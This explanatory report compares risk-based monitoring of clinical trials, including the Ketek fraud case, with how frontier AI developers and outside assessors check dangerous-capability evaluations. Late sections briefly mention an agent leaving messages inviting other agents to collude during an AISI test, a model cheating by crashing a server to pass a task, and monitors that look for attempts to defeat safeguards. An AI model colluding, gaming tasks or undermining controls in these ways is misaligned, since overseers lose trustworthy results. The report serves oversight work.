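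When a trial team chose a site because of its triggers, software selected a low-scoring site in the same trial that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for a similar length of time. Monitors visited both sites, normally within four weeks of each other, and followed the same plan. The monitors knew which site had been chosen for its triggers, but a committee that did not know reviewed their grading of the serious findings.

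The researchers completed 42 pairs of visits. Monitors found at least one previously unidentified major or critical problem at 37 of the triggered sites (88.1%) and 34 of the untriggered sites (81.0%). The difference was 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.3 to 22.5). The team had hoped for at least 30 points, so the triggers failed on the study's main measure.

One reason is that more than 80% of ordinary sites had at least one major finding, so having one did not distinguish bad sites from good ones. More than half of the major findings concerned re-consent, in which participants sign a new form after the information about a trial changes. Often the change was a small addition to the list of side effects that a letter could have explained.

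Before the first analysis, the committee recommended a second comparison that excluded re-consent findings. In that comparison, the rates were 85.7% for triggered sites and 59.5% for untriggered ones, a difference of 26.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 44.4). Critical findings, the most serious grade, occurred at 36% of triggered sites and 19% of untriggered ones, although chance could explain that gap. The triggers therefore probably gave some indication of problems other than re-consent.

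Even on this more favourable measure, triggers are much better at showing that a site needs a visit than that it doesn't. Suppose a trial has 100 sites and triggers pick out 10. At the rates TEMPER found when re-consent findings are excluded, about nine of the 10 would have a major problem, but so would about 54 of the other 90. A sponsor that visited only the triggered sites would therefore miss about six in seven of the sites with major problems. The real proportion could differ, because TEMPER's untriggered sites were chosen to resemble the triggered ones in size and age and may not be typical.

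Better triggers might help. The only triggers with even a modest association with what monitors found were slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and general concern. High recruitment and missing forms, which many sponsors use as triggers, had no clear value. The number of roles the research nurse had in the trial was more informative. Excluding re-consent findings, monitors found a major or critical problem on 94% of visits where the nurse had fewer than three roles, but on only 48% of visits where the nurse had six. Stenning and colleagues think a capable nurse who can take on much of the work is important to a well-run site.

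*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (2015) describes a smaller study, run within a large international trial, that had more success with central statistical monitoring. According to Klatte, monitors found major or serious problems at 11 of 12 sites with high statistical scores, but at only two of nine sites with low scores, even though regional staff had picked those nine as potentially problematic. The measures were specific to that trial, which may have made them more useful than TEMPER's. Combining the two studies gives a risk ratio of 1.83 in favour of triggered visits, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, so the effect is very uncertain.

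Sponsors might also catch more problems without visiting trial sites. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, reviewed the 312 major and critical findings from TEMPER's visits. After consulting 87 people who worked on trials, they judged that feasible central processes could have prevented or detected 306 of them (98%). For example, a log of who had signed the new consent form could have dealt with 163 findings. But this is a best-case estimate, made when the researchers already knew what the visits had found. A sponsor would have to pay for all the new processes, and nobody has shown that they would work together in a live trial. Some of the most useful ideas, such as giving sponsors access to hospitals' electronic records, seemed infeasible because of privacy and practical problems.

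### Effects on a trial's result

Cochrane found eight experiments in searches up to March 2021 and rated its confidence in each comparison. A moderate rating means that further research is likely to affect confidence in the estimate and may change the estimate itself.

| Comparison | Main result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter or intensive monitoring (ADAMON, OPTIMON) | About as many patients with uncorrected major violations | Moderate |
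| Triggered or untriggered visits (TEMPER and the smaller study) | Possibly more problems at triggered sites | Low |
| No routine visits or annual visits (START) | Fewer problems found without visits | Moderate |
| Targeted or remote SDV, or full SDV (MONITORING and a pilot study) | Few differences in the data | Low |
| Opening visits on request or at every site (one study) | No clear difference in recruitment or follow-up | Very low |

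None of these experiments tested whether trials with lighter monitoring give equally reliable answers about treatments. Brosteanu and colleagues state that ADAMON was not designed to measure how its findings affected the trials' results. To test this directly, researchers would need to know the right answer to each trial's question, or at least compare the reported result with the result after correcting all the errors.

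There is some indirect evidence. TEMPER's monitors found no sign of errors favouring one treatment over another, which are the kind most likely to mislead. Klatte also cites several studies in which researchers verified all of a finished trial's data. In one cancer trial, the errors in the primary outcome did not differ systematically between treatment groups. In three other trials, partly and fully verified data differed only slightly on the variables most important for safety and effectiveness.

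Many large randomised trials would therefore plausibly reach the same conclusion with lighter monitoring. But the studies that Klatte cites mostly test the value of comparing forms with notes, so they cannot show how much harm comes from errors that appear in both, such as readings from a faulty blood pressure cuff.

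## The audits and inspections behind lighter monitoring

A sponsor that sends monitors to fewer hospitals still faces several other checks. An ethics committee approves the trial and should hear about serious problems. Some trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, which can compare the treatment groups while the trial's staff remain blinded, and can recommend stopping. These committees do not normally visit hospitals to read medical notes, so they depend largely on what sponsors and investigators send them. Auditors and government inspectors can visit and read the records themselves, provided the hospitals and the sponsor have kept them.

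### Audit reports that regulators do not routinely see

Under section 3.11.2 of E6(R3), as published by the European Medicines Agency, sponsors should scale their independent audits to the trial's risks. They should consider how important the trial is to a marketing application, how many people are in it, how complex and dangerous it is, and what problems have already appeared. The sponsor of the blood-pressure trial might audit the contractor that runs its database, the largest hospital, and a hospital that keeps reporting adverse events late.

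ICH tells regulators not to request audit reports routinely, and says this is to preserve the independence and value of auditing. Auditors who expected an inspector to read their reports would probably write more cautiously, and managers might order fewer audits. A regulator may still ask for a report when it suspects serious noncompliance or during legal proceedings.

Auditors may know a trial is going wrong and tell only the sponsor, which would lose most from admitting it. ICH partly addresses this risk in section 3.12 by telling sponsors to notify the regulator, the ethics committee or both, as the law requires, of noncompliance likely to significantly affect participants or the results. The regulator should then learn about serious problems without seeing the audit report, but the sponsor decides which problems are serious enough to report.

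### How inspectors choose trials and sites

FDA staff told the Senate Committee on Finance (2007) that when a company applies to sell a drug, the agency typically inspects one or two of the sites that enrolled the most people. Large sites affect the result most, but a dishonest investigator at an average-sized site has little reason to expect an inspection under this policy.

In Europe, national inspectors carry out the inspections and the European Medicines Agency coordinates them. Some inspections are routine and others are "for cause", meaning that something in the application or an earlier inspection raised a concern. FDAnews' *EMA Clarifies ‘Triggers’ for Routine Versus For-Cause GCP Inspections* lists features that can prompt a routine inspection, such as a new kind of drug or a company's first application. Inspectors usually choose the pivotal trials, which are the main basis for the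 application. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Inspections and compliance*, the routine programme also selects partly at random, to cover a wide range of trials and places. A group of inspectors has been working on a pilot that uses individual patients' data to select sites, much as sponsors do in central monitoring.

The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* reports 1,076 inspections that the agency finished classifying that year. The agency classifies an inspection as "voluntary action" if inspectors found problems but left the site or company to correct them, and as "official action" if the problems justified regulatory action.

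| Inspected in the US programme | Total | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |
| Sponsors and their contractors | 99 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| Ethics committees | 86 | 78 | 6 | 2 |
| GLP laboratories | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

Only 2.5% of the investigator inspections led to official action. The FDA lists failure to ensure proper monitoring among the most common problems at sponsors.

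European inspectors visited 67 sites in 2024 for the committee that assesses marketing applications, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025). Fifteen of these inspections were for cause. The inspectors recorded 11 critical and 324 major findings, or five per site. Thirty-five major findings concerned monitoring, and 41 of all the findings concerned essential documents, which inspectors need to reconstruct what happened. Three concerned audits, including cases where sponsors had audited no hospitals or none of their contractors. In 2025 the number of inspections rose by 26%.

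These figures do not show what share of trials gets inspected. In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department found that the FDA could not identify all the trials under way. Inspections for a marketing application tend to happen after participants have finished treatment, so they do more to protect future patients than the people in the trial.

### What regulators can do about misconduct

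The FDA can send a warning letter, refuse to rely on the data, and disqualify investigators, who then can no longer receive experimental drugs. Debarment, a separate penalty that can follow a felony conviction related to drug regulation, bars a person from providing services to companies with approved or pending drug applications. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

In Europe, regulators use the inspection report as part of the evidence when deciding on the application. Bernabe (2020) quotes European guidance that major ethical flaws should count in that assessment, even if they do not directly change the drug's balance of benefits and risks.

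Under 21 CFR 312.56(b), a sponsor that finds an investigator breaking the rules must also act promptly. It must either bring the investigator into compliance or stop supplying the drug, end the investigator's participation and notify the FDA. In one large antibiotic trial, the sponsor did neither.

### Study 3014

In 2001 the FDA asked the drug company Aventis for more safety data on telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek, partly because of concern about liver damage. Aventis ran Study 3014, which enrolled more than 24,000 people at over 1,800 sites in less than four months. Aventis hired a contractor, PPD, to monitor the sites.

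The site that enrolled the most people belonged to Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor practising alone in Alabama who had never run an FDA-regulated trial. The protocol recommended at most 50 participants per site. In December 2001 Aventis allowed up to 500 without adequately adjusting its monitoring, and she enrolled 407. Aventis paid her $400 per participant, according to testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008). The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Aventis's successor, Sanofi-Aventis, gives the sequence of visits.

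| Visit | Enrolled by then | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|
| PPD monitors, 29 November 2001 | 65 | The study coordinator had dated consent forms for several participants and for the doctor |
| Aventis auditors, 17–18 January 2002 | 327 | More faults in consent forms; staff did not know which adverse events to report |
| PPD monitors, 18–21 February 2002 | 407 | Suspiciously similar blood results; people enrolled seconds apart; a consent signature that did not match the medical chart |
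| PPD monitors, 1–5 April 2002 | 407, all finished | Ineligible participants; no records showing that participants had the illnesses under study |

By early March, PPD and Aventis had verified data for 49 of the 407 participants, about 12%, although the monitoring plan called for 25%. The problems were so widespread that even this small sample exposed them. PPD staff also noticed that the site had reported no adverse events for its first 360 participants.

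Ann Marie Cisneros, one of the February monitors, telephoned Copernicus, the company that served as the trial's ethics committee, with her concerns. A staff member wrote a memo about the call, but it never reached the board that could have acted. Copernicus found the memo in January 2008. PPD also told Aventis about its concerns, but PPD's contract did not allow it to remove an investigator or report one to the FDA.

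#### The statistician's analysis

PPD suspected that the site was dividing one person's blood and submitting it as samples from several participants. At a meeting on 4 March, Aventis decided to have a statistician calculate how likely the matching results were to occur by chance. The statistician could not decide how close two results had to be to count as a match, so he compared the variation among samples taken on the same day with the variation in the full data. He repeated the comparison for the two next-largest sites.

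Results from the same day were more alike than expected at Kirkman Campbell's site, but this was also true at one of the other sites. He concluded that a "systematic pattern" at her site was unlikely. The comparison would have been reassuring only if the other site had been known to be sound. PPD had pointed out that this site might have the same problem, and the FDA found no evidence that Aventis investigated further.

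He also checked participants' dates of birth, because people who invent dates tend to favour certain digits, and found no such preference. However, Kirkman Campbell had mostly used the files of real patients, whose dates of birth would look normal. Telephoning some of these patients might have revealed more than either analysis. Paul Chew, a Sanofi-Aventis executive, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that many of them did not know they were in a trial, and that Aventis had not spoken to them.

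Aventis otherwise asked the doctor for explanations and had more than 125 memos placed in the site's files, many of them after every participant had finished. An Aventis manager said the memos were a way of training her but conceded that training her after the trial had little value. In July 2002 Aventis submitted the results, including her data, to the FDA.

#### What inspectors found

The FDA inspected the site in October 2002 because it had enrolled so many people, not because anyone had warned the agency. The inspector found signs of invented participants and data, and the FDA opened a criminal investigation. A grand jury indicted Kirkman Campbell on 21 counts. She pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a form for a participant who did not exist. A court sentenced her to 57 months in prison, fined her $557,251 and ordered her to pay Aventis $925,775, according to the FDA's disqualification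 notice.

The agency inspected eight sites and judged the data from four unreliable. Its reviewers concluded in March 2004 that they could not trust the data from any site, because monitoring had failed to detect the problems they found. But according to records that the FDA cited in 2007, monitors and auditors had detected much of what was wrong at Kirkman Campbell's site, which suggests that detection was not the main failure there. Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, testified that an Aventis employee had told him of 18 investigators with significant GCP problems.

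If those 18 were the only bad sites among about 1,800, eight random inspections would have had about an 8% chance of reaching one. Choosing the largest sites worked much better here, but it would have missed fraud at a site with 30 participants.

The FDA still approved Ketek on 1 April 2004, without relying on Study 3014. The Senate committee found that the agency had assessed the drug's safety mainly from reports of adverse events in countries where it was already on sale. In 2007, after reports of liver damage and a change in how it judged antibiotics, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

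The FDA did not open a criminal investigation of Aventis until 2006. Loveland recommended prosecution, but the US attorney declined, partly because the FDA had not relied on the faulty study and had approved the drug anyway. Loveland told the House committee that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Aventis knew the data were false when it submitted them. Aventis had an answer to each allegation, though the answers were unconvincing taken together.

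Chew maintained that Aventis had submitted the study in good faith and had been unable to confirm fraud, partly because companies lack the powers of criminal investigators. That may be true, but proof of fraud was the wrong test because, as Loveland pointed out, the FDA needs reliable data, and carelessness can make data unreliable just as dishonesty can. By March 2002 Aventis had ample reason to doubt the site's data.

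Detection therefore did little good until the FDA found the problems itself. The site enrolled another 342 people after the first monitoring visit and another 80 after the audit. Stopping enrolment at either point would have kept people from joining a badly run trial, while further visits would mostly have added to the list of unresolved problems. E6(R3) is still fairly mild about this, recommending that the sponsor "consider terminating" a site's participation when serious noncompliance persists. A monitoring plan would be stronger if it named findings that automatically pause enrolment and gave that decision to someone who does not depend on finishing the trial quickly.

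### Lighter monitoring without inspectors

The experiments on lighter monitoring were run with these outside checks in place. In ADAMON, the hospitals in both groups worked under the same laws, had to keep the same records and could expect the same government inspectors. The trial therefore cannot show that lighter monitoring would work where nobody outside the sponsor could demand the records or reject the results.

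It is also unclear how much inspections and penalties deter misconduct. The low rate of official action could mean that investigators behave well because they fear an inspection, or that few would cheat anyway. The FDA paused routine on-site inspections during the pandemic. Official action followed 5 of 544 investigator inspections in 2020 and 15 of 609 in 2024. This rise is not good evidence that fewer inspections led to more misconduct, because the numbers are small and the agency does not inspect a random sample of sites.

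Sponsors may be less likely than investigators to face FDA enforcement. A former head of the FDA's inspection division told Senate staff that the agency rarely investigated companies because it was a "losing game". Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports that all ten warning letters the programme issued in 2025 went to investigators. Penalties can also take years. The FDA began proceedings to debar Kirkman Campbell almost three years after her sentencing, and in February 2008, while in prison, she was still legally eligible to work on trials.

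Losing a study is probably a stronger threat to a sponsor, because the sponsor may have to repeat years of work. Aventis lost the use of a trial with 24,000 participants, though it still got its drug approved. Chew said that the company had since begun visiting sites soon after their first participants enrolled, limited how many people each site could enrol and how quickly, and trained staff to deal with suspected fraud. These changes suggest that inspections and public scrutiny can change a company's procedures after a scandal, but the evidence is one company's account of its own reforms.

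## Scaling AI tests to risk and scaling the checks on those tests

Frontier AI developers already adjust their testing to risk. A model that might help someone attack a power grid gets more tests than a minor update to an old model. The clinical equivalent would be running larger trials of more dangerous drugs. This differs from risk-based quality management, in which monitors and auditors check whether staff ran a trial properly and whether its data are reliable, however large the trial is.

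### More tests or closer checks

Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking ability on 100 tasks and has decided in advance that a score of 40% would call for stronger safeguards. The model would solve half the tasks with working tools, but a fault in the test harness cuts off its terminal in 40 runs. It solves 30 of the other 60 tasks, so its score is 30%.

The developer adds 200 more tasks because it is worried about this model. The fault affects the same share of runs, so the score is still 30%. The margin of error shrinks from about 9 percentage points to about 5, which makes the developer more confident in a wrong score.

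Instead of running more tasks, the developer could ask someone outside the testing team to read five of the 70 failed transcripts, chosen at random. There would be about a 99% chance that at least one came from a run with a dead terminal. The developer could arrange the same check for a model it considered harmless and had tested only lightly.

Extra tests can expose a fault if they do not share it. A second team with its own harness would probably get a score near 50%, and both teams would then look for the cause of the disagreement. But tripling the number of tasks in the same harness would not expose the fault, just as comparing 300 blood pressure readings with the notes would not reveal a faulty cuff.

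How much to test a model should depend mainly on how dangerous it might be, while how closely to check a test should depend on the decisions that will be based on its result. GCP similarly separates the risk to participants from the importance of the data. A more dangerous model can therefore need more testing but less checking of each test. If the developer has already decided to put its strongest safeguards on its largest model, a mistake in that model's hacking score will change little. A mistake in a quick automated test of a smaller model could do a lot of harm if that test is the only reason for releasing the model without those safeguards.

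### What triggers fuller testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold, at which it requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also requires them during development.

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and can include an old model if OpenAI changes how people may use it, for instance by letting them train it further. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, on each covered model before deployment. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold.

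The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive. A Deep Dive might involve experts probing the model by hand, laboratory studies, or tests by outside organisations. If OpenAI trains a smaller model to imitate one already judged to be below High (a process called distillation), the smaller model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

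OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it was developing in 2026, shows how early results can lead to more testing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It then ran more evaluations. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how OpenAI was already applying its strictest security requirements to work with Astra because the model might be Critical.

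This kind of system works less well when early tests underestimate what a model can do. If the scores stay below the preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. In the hacking example, the dead terminal would keep the score at 30%, removing the main reason for a Deep Dive that might have exposed the fault. OpenAI plans periodic Deep Dives to validate the automated tests, but the framework sets no schedule for them. OpenAI still applied the April 2025 version of the framework to Astra in September 2026, though it had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

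Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a reporting calendar than on a fixed sequence of tests. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report gives each model's results on capability evaluations and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A new release does not by itself require a new Risk Report.

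Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. The policy leaves the choice of evaluations largely to judgement, because Anthropic does not think it can yet specify in advance which results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

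The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses regular "early warning evaluations" of the company's most powerful models. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The company may test more often if progress speeds up. It has revised the framework several times, so these details may have changed.

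All three companies therefore adjust testing to a model's likely capabilities. They also decide for themselves whether a new model is different enough to need more testing.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and to assess and reduce that risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while others have to demonstrate compliance another way. So, as with monitoring in clinical trials, the law sets the duty and a separate document explains how to fulfil it. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

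In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. This framework uses legal thresholds for computing power to define which models it covers, but the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

A signatory to the Code carries out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. It also runs lighter evaluations, for example automated tests, at suitable trigger points, such as a certain amount of training or a new stage of development. It must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable.

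The Code is more lenient towards a "similarly safe or safer" model. The signatory compares the new model with a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. For a given risk, the new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
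- No known difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards would be likely to increase the risk.

The signatory then does not have to try to bring in independent external evaluators, as it otherwise must. This is a sensible way to save effort, and resembles the MHRA's faster route for trials that closely match a recently approved one. But the exemption depends heavily on the quick benchmarks, so a harness fault that lowered the new model's scores could help exempt the model from the outside testing most likely to reveal the fault.

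The Code also requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level of access for each of these standards. The levels are the paper's interpretation and are not part of the Code.

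| Level | What evaluators can use | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's inputs and outputs, with minimal information about how the company built and tested it | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to train it further, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

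The last entry combines both kinds of scaling. A step change in capability is a reason to test the model more deeply, and a release decision that depends on the results is a reason to check them more carefully. Deeper access can help with both, but only if evaluators have time to use it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest testing periods the paper describes exceed 20 working days.

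### Who checks the evaluations

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the robustness of the test methods as well as the scores. It may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. According to the framework, these experts may know about biology or another relevant risk area without being AI experts. A biologist could recognise that a question about growing bacteria was unrealistic, but might not notice that a grading program had marked correct answers wrong.

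Anthropic asks staff for comments on each Risk Report, including on weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review is close to a clinical audit, but it does not cover the substance of Anthropic's conclusions, so the reviewers could confirm that a report came out on time without checking whether its hacking scores were right.

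In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The scores may therefore have been too low, although Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was small. It began to track such gaps systematically. The most recent evaluations at the time had also finished three days late, and Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation.

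External review of a Risk Report is required only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a degree specified in the policy and the published version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have about 30 days to comment on its reasoning. The policy does not guarantee them access to the transcripts, so they might accept a score of 30% without learning about the dead terminals.

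Most external testing adds new evidence without examining the developer's own tests. OpenAI says it invites outside teams to apply their own methods to early versions of its models, to supplement its internal evaluations. For GPT-5, these teams tested hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. A disagreement with OpenAI's results could reveal a mistake in either set of tests. But if an outside team tests a different ability, its results provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's test harness worked.

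METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and METR ran its own evaluations. It plans to repeat the review periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. The review somewhat resembles a GLP inspection of a whole laboratory, though METR mainly assessed the risks from the companies' AI rather than the quality of their tests.

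### Assessors inside OpenAI

A new pilot comes closer to an audit of the evaluations themselves. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce said its staff planned to begin six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December 2026. They would examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI agreed to let them see selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and the unedited reasoning of several models. With that access, they could find problems that a reader of the final report would miss.

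OpenAI still controls much of the process. It approves each assessor and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In these respects the arrangement is more open than most clinical audits, whose reports regulators do not routinely see. The pilot covers only alignment evaluations, so it would exclude a test of hacking ability.

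OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months. One of the team's questions is whether evaluations can draw out a model's attempts to undermine its developer's controls. If they cannot, a good result on them would not be reassuring.

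According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies had promised more in September, when they committed to giving outsiders access like that of employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

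Publication rules could also limit the programme's value. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a faulty evaluation if the company can release the model in the meantime.

### How much an auditor can conclude

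An audit of a developer can range from reading documents the company has chosen to investigating its computers, staff and decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the developer, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. In the hacking example, they might confirm that the model scored 30% in the developer's harness, while assuming that the developer had given them the right model and a complete set of results.

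At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company. They might compare the reported score with the original logs, interview the people who ran the test, and ask who decided that 30% was low enough. Depending on the audit's scope, they may also need access to the model's internal workings, training records, or records of the company's computer use.

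AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require even deeper access, because auditors would take less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Auditors could rule out company deception serious enough to affect their conclusions only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues do not consider either level feasible yet. They recommend that all frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

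These levels mostly describe how far an auditor must trust the company. That trust matters a great deal if managers could hide bad results, as the sponsor's conduct in the Ketek trial suggests they sometimes do. But the dead terminals would have misled the developer as well as the auditor, so honest staff could have handed over every file and still reported the wrong score. To find such mistakes, auditors also have to examine the test itself, so Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own measures and make sure that evaluations measure what they are supposed to.

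The proposal also addresses how quickly findings go out of date. Auditors would review slow-changing things like governance periodically, look again after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. Each conclusion would include the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when they no longer held. For example, an audit of the hacking test might lapse when the developer replaced the harness.

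### Counterparts and gaps

Several parts of risk-based quality management already have rough counterparts in AI practice, but most of these counterparts deal with how dangerous the model is rather than how reliable the test is.

| In clinical trials | Closest AI counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-to-quality factors | Lists of dangerous capabilities and the ways they could cause harm | A list of what makes each evaluation reliable, such as working tools and adequate elicitation |
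| Quality tolerance limits | Scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold | Limits on faults in the test, such as the share of runs that fail for technical reasons |
| Monitoring in proportion to risk | Internal review of results and reports | A rule directing closer checks to the evaluations on which a release depends |
| Centralized monitoring | OpenAI's automated monitoring of model behaviour | A search for faulty runs as well as dangerous behaviour |
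| Audits | Embedded assessments and Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Regular examination of the evaluations that support release decisions |
| Regulatory inspections | The Commission's powers to request information and evaluate models | A routine programme for inspecting evaluation records |

Centralized monitoring may be the easiest gap to close. OpenAI requires automated monitoring of all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. It looks for behaviour such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, but similar software could presumably also look for unresponsive terminals and grading errors.

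Better documentation would also help auditors decide which tests to check most closely. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured, evidence-based safety documentation before they continue frontier training runs. OpenAI is still writing a framework for this documentation, which could identify the evaluations that support each safety claim.

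Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework currently requires evaluations to be checked more closely when more depends on their results. The companies may do more internally than they publish, but under their written rules, extra attention goes mostly to models that already look dangerous. A low score that clears a model for release can receive the least scrutiny, even though it may be the only evidence that the model does not need stronger safeguards.

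## A risk-based checking plan for a frontier evaluation

A developer could apply risk-based quality management to the scores it uses to decide how to release a model. The illustrative plan in this section combines trial practice with advice that evaluators have published, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Translating the terms

| In a clinical trial | In a frontier evaluation | Where the match is poor |
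|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The organisation responsible for the evaluation, usually the developer | An outside evaluator may run the test without controlling the model |
| Site | An evaluation suite: a set of tasks with its own grading and staff | Suites measure different things and often share software |
| Source record | The transcript, with logs from the computers the model used | A faulty harness can damage the record as well as the run |
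| Protocol deviation | A run that departs from the evaluation plan, for example because a tool was missing | The model can cause the departure, not just the staff |
| Primary endpoint | The score that decides which safeguards the model needs | There is no comparison group |

The source record is the part of clinical trial practice that transfers best to AI evaluations. In an evaluation, this record is the transcript, which software writes while the model works, so the typing errors that trial monitors spend time checking for are rare. The equivalent of source data verification is to grade a transcript again and check whether the new score matches the original.

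Of the concepts borrowed from clinical trials, "site" fits frontier evaluations least well. Hospitals have separate staff and equipment, but when a developer runs a model 4,000 times, the runs share a harness, a grader and a copy of the model, so a fault in any of these could affect every run.

Runs can affect one another. In a July 2026 test by the British AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Where a clinical trial would compare sites, a developer can compare a suite's results with those from an older model, another organisation's harness, or tasks whose outcome it already knows.

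Faults that affect every measurement are more serious in an evaluation than in a trial because the endpoints differ. A trial compares two groups, so if every blood pressure cuff read 12 mmHg too high, the difference between drug and placebo would stay the same. An evaluation compares a score with a fixed threshold, so an error shared by every run directly affects the result.

A model can also spoil a run without breaking a rule. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built. For example, a model might crash a server to pass a task meant to test whether it can exploit a particular flaw. That would be cheating even if no rule forbade crashes.

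### Critical-to-quality factors

A dangerous-capability evaluation has at least seven critical-to-quality factors: isolation from real systems, the right model version, a working harness, uncontaminated tasks, valid scoring, adequate elicitation and complete records. Isolation protects people outside the test, much as safety reporting protects trial participants. The other six determine whether the result is reliable.

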